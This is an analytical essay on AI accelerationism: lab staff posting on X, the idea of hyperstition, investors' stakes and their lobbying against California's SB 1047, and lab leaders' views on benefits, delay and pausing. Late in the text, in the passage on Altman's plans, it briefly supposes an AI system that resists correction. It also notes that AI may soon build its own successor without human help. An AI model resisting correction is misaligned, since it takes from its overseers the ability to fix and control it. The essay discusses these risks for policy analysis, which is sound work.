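In January 2025, hints from OpenAI staff led to rumours that the company had secretly built artificial general intelligence. OpenAI had recently announced that it was testing o3, the successor to o1, and its researcher Stephen McAleer wrote that he "kinda" missed the days of AI research before "we" knew how to create superintelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025) took this to suggest that OpenAI had found a clear path to superintelligence. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen,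 who had noticed OpenAI employees becoming "almost euphorically" optimistic, speculated that the company's models might soon be able to automate AI research.

Noam Brown, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, complained of "lots of vague AI hype" and said the company had not achieved superintelligence. Three days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI had not built artificial general intelligence and would not deploy it the next month. He told followers to cut their expectations by a factor of 100. But Altman had caused some of the excitement he was trying to calm. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, points out that Altman had written earlier that month that the company knew "how to build AGI".

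Cryptic posts can lead readers to see secrets that aren't there. In a small prediction market, *Is any Silly Roon Tweet from 2024 actually cool insider info*, traders bet on whether a pseudonymous account's apparently nonsensical posts contained inside information. The account's owner is believed to work at OpenAI. The market's creator thought the account's serious posts had revealed inside information, but at the end of the year found no proof that any of the silly ones had.

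### What people gain by posting

The most obvious benefit of hinting is publicity. Hints are free to post and reach journalists, customers and investors. OpenAI has also paid to reach this audience by buying TBPN, a live technology show popular on X, for a rumoured "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, according to Axios.

Posts can also influence the company. An engineer who worked at OpenAI for about a year from May 2024 wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (calv.info) that someone there would probably read and consider any tweet about the company that went viral. A friend of his joked that "this company runs on twitter vibes". An employee who disagrees with a decision might therefore get more attention by posting about it than by sending a memo. Brown similarly corrected his colleagues in front of their customers when he complained about hype.

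Posts also help with recruitment, though nobody seems to have measured how much. The same engineer, who no longer worked at a big lab, advised founders whose start-ups were making no progress to consider joining one. Researchers can win an audience by mocking a competitor. When Musk claimed that xAI's next model would be artificial general intelligence, Gabriel Petersson of OpenAI joked that the race was now to be "first to 10 AGIs". Futurism's *AGI in the Sky* describes Musk fuming in the replies.

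E/acc may appeal to researchers because it eases their consciences as well as making them popular. Dan Hendrycks, a critic of e/acc, told Dodds that it was a "balm" for highly paid researchers whose work would put many people out of a job, because it gave them a cosmic story in which they were the heroes. Verdon gave a similar account of why he started the movement, but he thought the engineers deserved to feel like heroes.

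### Hyperstition

Some people who post about AI hope that predicting the future will help bring it about. They call this "hyperstition", a word the Warwick group made from "hype" and "superstition". In a 2015 passage that Shanahan and Singler quote, Land contrasts hyperstitions with superstitions, which are merely false beliefs, and says capitalism is especially sensitive to hyperstitions because it depends so much on confidence. The group's website also defined hyperstition as a "coincidence intensifier" and a "call to the Old Ones", who are monsters in Lovecraft's fiction.

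The sensible part of this idea predates Land. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy with the example of a solvent bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Posts about AI could work the same way if they persuaded engineers to join the labs and investors to pay for more chips.

Researchers could measure the posts, the investment and the job applications, but it would be much harder to show that the posts caused the investment or the applications. A better model would produce both excited posts and new investment even if no investor used X. A good test would need excitement to rise for some reason unrelated to the technology. The rumours of January 2025 would not meet that condition, since OpenAI had announced o3 only weeks before.

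Failed prophecies also cannot count as evidence against hyperstition if people apply the word only to prophecies that come true. Merton's example of the bank run does not have this problem.

A narrower claim, that stories about AI can shape a model, is easier to test. Labs train their models on text from the internet, and Shanahan and Singler describe people who want to fill future training data with stories about the kind of AI they would like to exist. A lab could train two models on the same text, add the stories for only one, and compare how they behave. The result would not show whether optimism can speed up an industry.

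### Why a feed is a poor survey

No published study seems to have counted or coded lab employees' posts about acceleration. *Tweeting AI* (2017) compared experts' tweets about AI with other people's and examined whether they were optimistic, but it came out five years before e/acc. *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024) used software to score the sentiment of tweets about an open letter on AI. The scores didn't reflect a change in the conversation that the researchers could see, so they also coded keywords. Such software may struggle because wording alone doesn't always show what a writer means. In McAleer's post, for example, "I kinda miss" could be regret, a boast or a joke.

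The largest of these studies, *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), covers 931,640 Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2026. A language model labelled the toxic posts, and the researchers checked its labels against human ones. In 21 communities with strong views for or against AI, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in four general AI communities. The study does not pick out lab employees, but it shows that the argument looks much nastier in the polarised communities than in the general ones.

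A search for "e/acc" on X gives a biased sample of lab staff, because it finds only people who chose to join the argument. OpenAI had more than 3,000 employees by mid-2025, according to calv.info. Suppose that 60 of them posted about the pace of AI and 45 of those wanted it to go faster. Those 45 would be three-quarters of the posters but only about 1.5% of the staff, and the views of the roughly 2,940 employees who didn't post would still be unknown.

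Many of the loudest voices also don't work at the labs. *What is up with e/acc* suggests that the movement "barely exists", and that trolls, annoyed opponents and journalists looking for the other side of the story make it seem larger. It also suggests that the real opposition to AI safety may be more like an OpenAI employee who has heard a little about the risks but hasn't yet thought about them. Such an employee would have little reason to post about acceleration.

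Readers who know the subject disagree about when accelerationists are joking. In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, one commenter thought e/acc was ironic, and another replied that its supporters seemed earnest and thought they were the good guys. Altman wrote on Reddit that his company had achieved artificial general intelligence "internally", then edited the comment to say he was obviously joking.

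X's algorithm adds to the distortion by determining which posts people see. After Forbes identified Verdon as the person behind the Beff Jezos account, he described himself as "just a gentle Canadian" and said that Beff Jezos was so intense because that is "what gets algorithmically amplified". He had good reason to distance himself from his more extreme posts, but the explanation is plausible, since a calm post saying that the benefits and risks are both large would probably reach fewer people.

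Employers also limit what staff can say. The former OpenAI engineer could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on, and he says OpenAI did more safety work than its critics supposed but published little of it. Platformer reported that the "Right to Warn" signatories said confidentiality agreements had kept them quiet. Posts from 2022 and 2023 therefore probably make OpenAI's staff look more enthusiastic than they were.

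### The change of tone in 2026

In 2026, some of the most widely read posts by lab staff openly criticized their companies' actions. OpenAI employees objected on X to the super PAC that their president was helping to fund. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X in a thread that explained his fears about safety and got over 100 million views within two days. Another Anthropic employee then wrote that he thought there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone in the next decade. In 2024, by contrast, six of the thirteen people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter withheld their names.

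Coxon's audience also extended far beyond the AI industry. In January 2026 X had about 125 million daily users on mobile phones, and Axios says that people interested in AI were a tiny subset of them. But the 100 million views may have come from fewer people, since one person can view a post several times, and they are not evidence that many of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him. Anthropic's leaders have talked about catastrophe for years, so an employee who puts the risk above 10% is not necessarily contradicting them. The OpenAI employees who criticised the company president's political spending broke more clearly with their employer.

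Company leaders were also using X more, so staff criticism appeared alongside a growing number of corporate announcements. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, opened an account in July with a post supporting open AI models, and Mark Zuckerberg returned to posting after years of near silence.

Some employees may have become more worried as the models improved, while others may have had the same worries in 2023 but kept quiet because they could have lost their shares by speaking. Readers of the feed can't tell these explanations apart without a count of who posted and who stayed silent each year.

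## Investors who favour acceleration and their stakes in the labs

Several of the AI industry's investors have argued explicitly, under their own names, for developing AI quickly, whereas lab employees' posts are harder to interpret. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have gone furthest. Their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), managed $106 billion in March 2026, according to Newcomer's *Two Huge Exits Show the Power of a16z's Megafund Model*. Such firms raise money from pension funds, universities and wealthy families, buy shares in young companies, and make most of their profit from the few that become enormous.

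In December 2023, two months after Andreessen's manifesto, Horowitz announced that the firm would start backing political candidates and would judge them on technology alone. If candidates wanted to "choke off important technologies", he wrote, "we are against them." In July 2024, he and Andreessen published "The Little Tech Agenda", in which they called bad government policies "the #1 threat" to start-ups.

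Vinod Khosla, whose firm invested in OpenAI in 2019, wrote in The Information after Altman's dismissal that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have delayed the benefits of AI. He was probably wrong about why the directors fired Altman. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the venture firm Founders Fund, told a private audience in 2025 that the Antichrist of the 21st century is "a luddite who wants to stop all science", according to recordings that The Washington Post obtained. He gave Eliezer Yudkowsky as an example.

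Garry Tan of Y Combinator also used the e/acc label but held a milder position. In April 2024 he said he supported some AI regulation and was worried about monopolies.

These investors also quarrel with each other. In March 2024 Khosla asked Andreessen on Twitter whether he would "open source the Manhattan Project". Khosla thought publishing powerful models would help China, and Andreessen accused him of lobbying to ban open-source AI.

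Most of the labs' large shareholders have published nothing like this. An investor who buys shares in a lab expects it to make money, but may still want strict safety rules or have no opinion about them.

### Who owns what

Andreessen Horowitz has backed at least five AI developers. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) confirms that the firm is an OpenAI investor, and OpenAI (2026) named it as a co-leader of a $122 billion funding round in March. The firm also joined both of xAI's $6 billion rounds in 2024 (Fortune, 2024; xAI, 2024). Elon Musk's SpaceX has since bought xAI, so Andreessen Horowitz's xAI shares have become a stake in SpaceX.

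The other three, all smaller, are Mistral, a French company that publishes many of its models; Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence; and Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded.

OpenAI does not publish how much each investor owns. *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), an unofficial list of its shareholders, gives Andreessen Horowitz 0.79%. At the March valuation of $852 billion, that stake would have been worth about $6.7 billion, or roughly 6% of the assets the firm manages. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that reported on the list, thinks somebody reconstructed it from public filings and private share sales, so its percentages are estimates.

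In the table, only the first seven rows concern investors quoted above. The others are there for comparison.

| Investor | Lab | Round and date | Sum or share | Board seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | OpenAI | Bought shares in 2023; co-led $122 billion round, March 2026 | About 0.8% (unofficial) | None |
| Andreessen Horowitz | xAI | $6 billion rounds, May and December 2024 | Not disclosed | None known |
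| Andreessen Horowitz | Mistral | Led €385 million round, December 2023 | Not disclosed | Anjney Midha, who has since left the firm |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Safe Superintelligence | $1 billion round, September 2024 | Not disclosed | None known |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Thinking Machines Lab | Led $2 billion round, July 2025 | Not disclosed | None known |
| Khosla Ventures | OpenAI | 2019 | About $50 million | None |
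| Founders Fund | Anthropic | $30 billion round, February 2026 | Not disclosed | None known |
| Thrive Capital | OpenAI | Led share purchase, 2023; later rounds | About 2% (unofficial) | None |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 2019 to 2023 | About 27% (unofficial) | None; non-voting observer, 2023–2024 |
| Amazon | Anthropic | From 2023 | Over $100 billion | None |
| Amazon | OpenAI | March 2026 round | $50 billion agreed, $35 billion of it conditional | None |
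| Alphabet (Google) | Anthropic | From 2023 | Over $100 billion | None |

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic at the company's IPO price that November. Mint's *Anthropic IPO* names Founders Fund among Anthropic's prominent backers. A co-founder of Founders Fund likened an AI safety advocate to the Antichrist, but the firm owns part of Anthropic, the lab that talks most about AI safety.

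Many investors back competing labs. *Who backs Anthropic*, an unofficial list, includes at least eight of the firms in OpenAI's March announcement, among them Sequoia, Coatue and Fidelity. Sequoia and Fidelity also invested in xAI. An investor with shares in every leading lab has little reason to care which one wins, but more reason to dislike a slowdown that applies to all of them. It would also suffer, however, if a disaster at one lab turned the public against the whole industry.

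### Money and its conditions

The clearest evidence that investors influence the labs comes from the conditions they attach to their money. In October 2024 OpenAI's investors obtained the right to ask for their money back if the company didn't restructure its for-profit arm within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, promised up to $40 billion in 2025 but could halve the sum if the restructuring didn't happen by the end of that year. OpenAI completed it in October 2025. The terms changed who could profit from the company and how much, but they didn't require it to release anything sooner.

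Amazon's terms come closer to rewarding speed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of the $50 billion Amazon agreed to invest depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a similar deal from April 2026, in which Amazon gave Anthropic $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more tied to certain milestones. Nobody has shown that either lab hurried a model to collect the money. Investors can create an incentive to go faster without being accelerationists, and Amazon hasn't campaigned for accelerationism.

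Some backers are also suppliers. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud computing over ten years. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's total purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could survive a pause of some months. But it would have to keep paying for most of the computers during a pause, so a long one would be much more expensive for Anthropic than for a company that rented chips by the week.

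### Boards and inside information

None of the investors quoted above has a board seat at OpenAI or Anthropic. A seat would seem the obvious way for an investor to speed up a lab, because directors can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors. In November 2023 investors had no vote on whether Altman stayed, but Microsoft influenced the outcome by offering jobs to his staff.

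Anthropic's outside investors have less formal power than their money would suggest. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic and elect a majority of its directors. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Business partners, a group that would include Amazon and Google, mainly hold shares with no vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but outside investors alone can't.

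Investors without a board seat may still receive confidential figures about a company's sales and plans. They could use these to press for a faster release, but such conversations are private and no documented case has come out. The public evidence shows a lab using access to information to control its investors, which a company can do when investors are competing to buy its shares. Altman said under oath that OpenAI had told investors with access to its confidential information that they would lose that access if they made more than passive investments in competitors.

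### Going public

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion. It now reports its results every quarter, so a missed growth target is more visible than it would be at a private company. Shareholders can't replace Anthropic's founders, but they can sell their shares. If the share price falls, recruits value their pay packages less and new capital costs more.

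Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic promises less in the filing. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company commits to letting outside evaluators work inside it but says that slowing frontier AI development has to be an industry-wide effort. He also thinks the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and understates how much the company would give up for safety.

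Lawyers write these filings to protect a company from lawsuits, so the tone is weak evidence of what Anthropic will do. But it suggests what the company thought investors wanted to hear. Anthropic's behaviour in a bad quarter, with a finished model and unresolved safety results, would be better evidence, but its shares had not been trading long enough for such a quarter to occur.

Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* that OpenAI had filed confidentially in June, but Anthropic listed first. The success of Anthropic's listing increased the pressure on OpenAI to follow quickly, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. OpenAI would need attractive growth figures to do that, which gives its managers a reason to keep releasing products whatever they think of e/acc.

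### Founders, media and lobbyists

Venture investors also help founders they don't fund by introducing them to customers, recruits and other investors. Y Combinator has trained thousands of founders, and Altman was its president until 2019. In June 2024 it organised a letter against a California AI safety bill, and more than 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Most of the signatories built products with AI and had no say in how frontier labs trained their models.

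Andreessen Horowitz has its own podcasts, newsletters and media staff. Not Boring's *a16z*, a long and admiring essay published in January 2026, calls the firm the best-marketed in venture capital. To his credit, its author discloses that he advised the firm's cryptocurrency arm for more than two years and that Andreessen is an investor in his fund, but someone who came across the essay's arguments only elsewhere would not know about these ties. The firm's essays and interviews have certainly spread its opinions. There is no good evidence that they have changed a lab's decision about a model, and lab leaders who already wanted to go fast did not need persuading.

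These investors have spent most visibly on lobbying. Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm have given $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes candidates who favour strict AI rules. They had already fought the California bill in 2024 and won.

### The fight over SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations, a larger amount than any developer was then known to have used. It also covered expensive modified versions of those models. Before training one, a developer would have had to:

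- write and follow a safety plan, and publish a version of it
- protect the model against theft
- be able to shut down every copy under its control.

Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors, report serious incidents within 72 hours and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage.

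Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would "hinder innovation and investment" and weaken American leadership in AI. NVCA (2024), the venture capital trade association, made a similar argument and cited the more than 4,200 Californian AI start-ups that had raised money since 2020. Hardly any of these start-ups would ever spend $100 million training one model. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator nevertheless presented the bill as a scheme by the market leaders to shut out "the little guy". Transformer found that no Big Tech company had publicly supported the bill.

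Opponents also warned that developers could go to jail. Wiener called this a scare tactic in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), where he also objected to other claims. The bill did contain a criminal penalty at that point, because developers would have certified their compliance under penalty of perjury. The penalty could have applied to someone who knowingly lied to the state, but not to someone who made an honest mistake. Wiener removed the perjury clause in August.

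The investors had a better argument about open models. Many start-ups build on models that Meta and others publish free of charge. Once a model is public, its developer can't switch off the copies or stop other people from removing its safeguards. If Meta feared being sued over what those people did, it might stop publishing, and start-ups that the bill didn't cover would lose free models to build on. Wiener answered part of this by limiting the shutdown rule to copies the developer controlled and by making anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result. The original developer could still have been liable if someone spent less than that. Whether that was a fault depends on how dangerous the model was, since developers should perhaps hesitate to publish a system that can help build a bioweapon.

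The labs disagreed among themselves:

| Company | Position on SB 1047 | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Washington should regulate frontier AI, and a state law would slow innovation |
| Google, Meta | Opposed | The bill would burden developers and, for Meta, discourage open models |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then leaned in favour | The amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs |
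| xAI | Musk supported it | AI is a potential risk to the public, so the state should regulate it |

At least two labs disagreed with important shareholders about the bill. Musk endorsed it three months after Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed it, invested in xAI. Google, already a large investor in Anthropic, also opposed the bill, while Anthropic cautiously favoured it. OpenAI agreed with Andreessen Horowitz, but it had its own reasons to avoid audits and lawsuits, so its position doesn't show that an investor persuaded it.

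The investors may have influenced OpenAI's letter indirectly. *Lies and deception*, a critical article on the journalist Garrison Lovely's Substack, traces how claims about the bill spread. In August, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up had money from Andreessen Horowitz, and several members of Congress attacked the bill. Nancy Pelosi cited both Li and the members when she came out against it, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members. The article says that some of the repeated claims were false, including that developers would have to obey guidance that did not yet exist. But politicians had their own objections. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the speaker of the state assembly that even the amended bill had "substantial problems", and nothing suggests that they were speaking for investors.

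The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Investors had spent the summer warning that the bill would crush small developers. Newsom shared their worry about innovation, but his main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, credits the Andreessen Horowitz partner Martin Casado with a "winning crusade" against the bill. Newsom vetoed the bill, but Google, Meta, OpenAI and Pelosi had also opposed it, so it is impossible to tell whether he would have signed it without Casado's campaign. Casado said that December that he was tired of venture capitalists leading the conversation about regulation. A year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53.

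### Does the ideology serve the portfolio?

Critics argue that investors in AI companies have adopted a philosophy opposed to government interference because they make more money without it. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, makes this case by surveying 18 of Andreessen Horowitz's worst investments for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. They include companion apps linked to suicide, gambling platforms, and a company whose software helps people cheat in job interviews. Johnston chose the examples because they were notorious, so they can't show what the firm's typical investment looks like. But they show that it would benefit from weak rules in many businesses besides frontier AI.

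The investors' defence is that they invest in what they already believe in. Andreessen's optimism is older than his OpenAI shares. The New Atlantis traces it through his 2011 essay "Why Software Is Eating the World", and reports that Thiel complained in 2014 that Silicon Valley expected a better future without planning one. Not Boring says that Andreessen Horowitz has made the same pitch since it raised its first fund. This history rules out the charge that the firm invented its beliefs to protect its AI holdings. It doesn't rule out self-interest, because Andreessen was also investing in software companies when he predicted that software would take over the economy.

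Andreessen and Khosla both want America to move fast on AI, but they take opposite positions on open models, and their holdings predict those positions better than their shared enthusiasm for speed does. Khosla, whose firm made a large early bet on OpenAI, opposes open models. Andreessen defends them, although free competitors should reduce the value of his own firm's OpenAI stake. His firm has also invested in Cursor, which makes software for programmers, and OpenRouter, which sells access to many competing models. Both companies gain from cheap and plentiful AI. Newcomer estimates that they returned more than $8 billion on about $320 million, and together they are worth more to the firm than its estimated share of OpenAI, so Andreessen's support for open models doesn't clearly go against his financial interest.

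An investor's financial stakes are weak evidence of why it holds its views, because a firm with shares in hundreds of companies will have a financial reason for almost any opinion about AI. SB 1047 spared small developers, so if Andreessen Horowitz had supported it, critics could have said that the firm wanted to handicap the big labs to help its start-ups. Anthropic, on the other side of the debate, faces the same suspicion because expensive rules might keep out poorer competitors. Founders Fund's stake in Anthropic is more informative, because it shows that Thiel's views on people who want to slow AI didn't stop his firm from backing a company with many of them when the price looked good.

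Motive also has no bearing on whether an argument is sound. The point about open models would be just as good if it came from someone with no financial stake. Motive matters more when people have to take a claim on trust, as start-up founders did if they signed a letter because an investor had told them they could go to jail.

The weakest part of the charge is the assumption that investors can make a lab repeat their opinions. Musk's support for SB 1047 is one counterexample, though he controlled xAI and could ignore a minority shareholder. Another is OpenAI's support in 2026 for New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois safety bill, SB 315. A group funded by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI employees had recently complained about the company's support for a different Illinois bill, which would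 have shielded AI companies from liability, and OpenAI withdrew that support before endorsing SB 315.

An investor with less than 1% of OpenAI and no board seat had little influence over the company. Researchers whom every competitor wanted to hire may have had more influence than a firm that helped lead the funding round.

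## What lab leaders say about progress and delay, 2024–2026

Lab leaders have publicly explained why they are building AI so quickly. Sam Altman published "The Intelligence Age" in September 2024 and "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025. Dario Amodei wrote about AI's benefits in "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024) and about its dangers in "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026). Mark Zuckerberg described Meta's plans in a short letter, "Personal Superintelligence," in July 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk mostly give their opinions in interviews, as does Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, supplies the labs with chips.

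The table shows what the six had said by mid-2026 about how large the benefits will be, when they will arrive, what harm delay would do and what would justify slowing down.

| Leader | Benefits | How soon | Cost of delay | Grounds for slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Cures for all diseases; everyone better off than anyone is now | Superintelligence possibly within "a few thousand days" of September 2024 | AI stays scarce, so cures wait and the rich benefit most | None stated, though alignment should come before wide distribution |
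| Amodei | 50 to 100 years of medical progress in 5 to 10 years | Powerful AI possibly by 2026 | Autocracies could take the lead | In January 2026 he thought a general slowdown unworkable |
| Zuckerberg | A personal superintelligence for everyone | "In sight" in July 2025 | None stated | None stated, though Meta may keep some models private |
| Hassabis | Perhaps an end to all disease | Human-level AI in 5 to 10 years (said in 2025) | None stated | A pause, if every company and country joined |
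| Musk | Abundance for everyone | AI smarter than any person by 2026 or 2027 (said in 2026) | None stated | Signed a call for a six-month pause in 2023 |
| Huang | A new industrial revolution | AI that passes most human tests within five years (said in 2024) | Less investment in making AI safer | None stated |

People usually choose their words less carefully in interviews than in essays, so the entries for Hassabis, Musk and Huang are a weaker guide to their settled views.

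### Cures and abundance

Amodei gives the fullest account of how AI would produce its benefits. He defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed, forming what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei believes that about one major discovery a year, such as gene editing or mRNA vaccines, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. He also argues that many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. He concludes that millions of brilliant AI researchers could make such discoveries at least ten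 times as fast. He expects the results to include a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

He calls these predictions guesses, and parts of the argument are shaky. A few scientists may make most of the discoveries because they have the best-equipped laboratories, and a discovery looks more obvious once somebody has made it. But he does explain why he doubts that AI could fit a century of biology into a single year. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and some experiments can't begin until others have finished.

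Altman makes bolder claims about speed and says less about how the cures would arrive. He said superintelligence could be "a few thousand days" away (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*), which would mean around early 2030 if he meant 2,000 days and late 2032 if he meant 3,000. In June 2025 he wrote that "the takeoff has started". He expected AI to produce new insights in 2026 and robots to do useful physical work in 2027.

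Altman's main reason is that researchers can use AI to improve AI. He imagines them doing ten years' work in one year, or even one month. The one-month pace would be 120 times the present rate, faster than the hundredfold speed-up Amodei doubts, but Altman means research done on computers, which isn't slowed by the time cells take to grow.

Zuckerberg is less interested in cures. He says that others in the industry want to automate all valuable work and leave people living "on a dole of its output", while Meta would give each person an AI to pursue their own goals. He also predicts that glasses able to see and hear what their wearer does will become people's main computers. Meta sells such glasses and would profit from the future he thinks best for humanity, though he could still be right about it.

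### What delay would cost

Altman worries mainly that there will not be enough AI. In "The Intelligence Age" he argued that computing power must become cheaper. Otherwise, he warned, people could fight wars over AI and it could become a tool for the rich, according to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*. In February 2025 he offered three observations about the economics:

1. A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.
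2. The price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months.
3. The value of steadily increasing intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

Altman concludes from his three observations that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to end soon. Under the first, if one step up in intelligence costs $1 billion, the next might cost $10 billion and the one after that $100 billion, which seems like a reason to stop spending at some point. The third is meant to remove that reason, because spending can continue if the value of each step grows faster than its cost. Altman supports the first observation by citing research on how models improve with scale, and the second by noting that the price of OpenAI's models fell about 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024. He gives no figures for the third, although his conclusion depends on it.

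In September 2025 Sam Altman made a more emotional case for building more computing power. He wrote that 10 gigawatts might be enough for AI to cure cancer, or to provide a tutor for every student on Earth. With too little power people would have to choose between them, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build." But he proposed a factory that would produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, and at that rate the second project would have to wait only ten weeks. The wait would be longer before the factory existed, but people could still cure cancer first. In the same post he called more computing power "the literal key to increasing revenue", so OpenAI has a financial reason to want it even if it doesn't lead to a cure.

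Amodei doesn't calculate how many deaths a delay in AI would cause, though doing so would strengthen the argument about lives lost. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If he is right that AI could prevent 95% of those deaths, each year of delay would eventually lead to more than nine million additional deaths from cancer alone. He thinks he can do more good by talking about AI's risks. In his view, people's choices can greatly change the risks, whereas market forces will deliver most of the benefits anyway unless a disaster prevents it.

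Amodei and an accelerationist can agree completely about the cures. The most important difference between them is that Amodei thinks the cures are coming anyway, so he has no duty to hurry them along. When he writes of a "moral imperative" in the essay, he means sharing the benefits with poor countries.

He does want democracies to move faster than autocracies. He proposes that they form a coalition, build AI quickly and deny their rivals chips and the equipment to make them. He thinks the harm from delay depends on who else is delayed. If every country slowed down equally, democracies would keep their lead.

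Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for using AI in biology, has suggested that the commercial race delayed some of AI's benefits. He told The Guardian in 2025 that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and done more work like AlphaFold, his company's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He thought this might have led to a cure for cancer. His view is almost the opposite of Andreessen's claim that slowing AI causes deaths.

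In a January 2026 podcast interview, Huang complained that respected people had spread a "doomer narrative" and scared others away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. He may be right that some safety improvements need money, but Nvidia profits from those investments because it sells chips to nearly everyone who makes them.

None of the six goes as far as Andreessen, who compared delay to murder. Altman's "let's go build" comes closest to treating speed as a duty, but even he describes delay only as a missed opportunity.

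### Whether the risk of catastrophe would make them stop

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman doesn't mention extinction in his later essay "The Gentle Singularity". He does write that "there are serious challenges to confront", and that a small fault in an AI could do a lot of damage when hundreds of millions of people use it, but he expects life during the singularity to feel "impressive but manageable".

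Altman's plan is to solve the alignment problem first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. But he doesn't say what OpenAI should do if it builds superintelligence before anyone solves alignment, or if a competitor is about to release an unsafe system. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine, when the default is for things to go badly.

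Altman's January 2025 essay makes it even harder to tell when he would slow down, because in it he calls OpenAI's policy of gradual releases the best way to make an AI system safe. On this view, holding a model back reduces safety. Gradual release can't be the whole plan for a system that might resist correction, which is presumably why he also wants to solve alignment first.

Amodei writes about catastrophe at much greater length. *The Adolescence of Technology* runs to about 20,000 words. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found its remedies more valuable than its warnings. In a passage that the engineer Glenn Lockwood quotes on his website, Amodei says that AI may be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help. At an Axios event in September 2025, he put the chance of things going "really, really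 badly" at 25%.

That estimate seems to be a strong reason to wait. AI could go really badly without killing everyone, so suppose that only a fifth of the 25%, or 5%, is the risk of extinction. If a year of safety work cut that risk by a tenth, it would fall by half a percentage point. This is more than the 0.38 points needed to justify a year's delay in the earlier calculation where AI prevents half of all deaths. Amodei would therefore have good reason to want a pause if he thought one would work.

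In January 2026 Dario Amodei thought a pause would not work. He argued that if one company stopped, others would build the technology almost as quickly, and that if all the companies in democracies stopped, autocracies would carry on. He preferred to keep advanced chips from China and use the resulting lead to build more carefully. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more open to stopping. He told Bloomberg at Davos that month that he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one. That condition is so demanding that it is unlikely to constrain Google unless governments arrange such an agreement.

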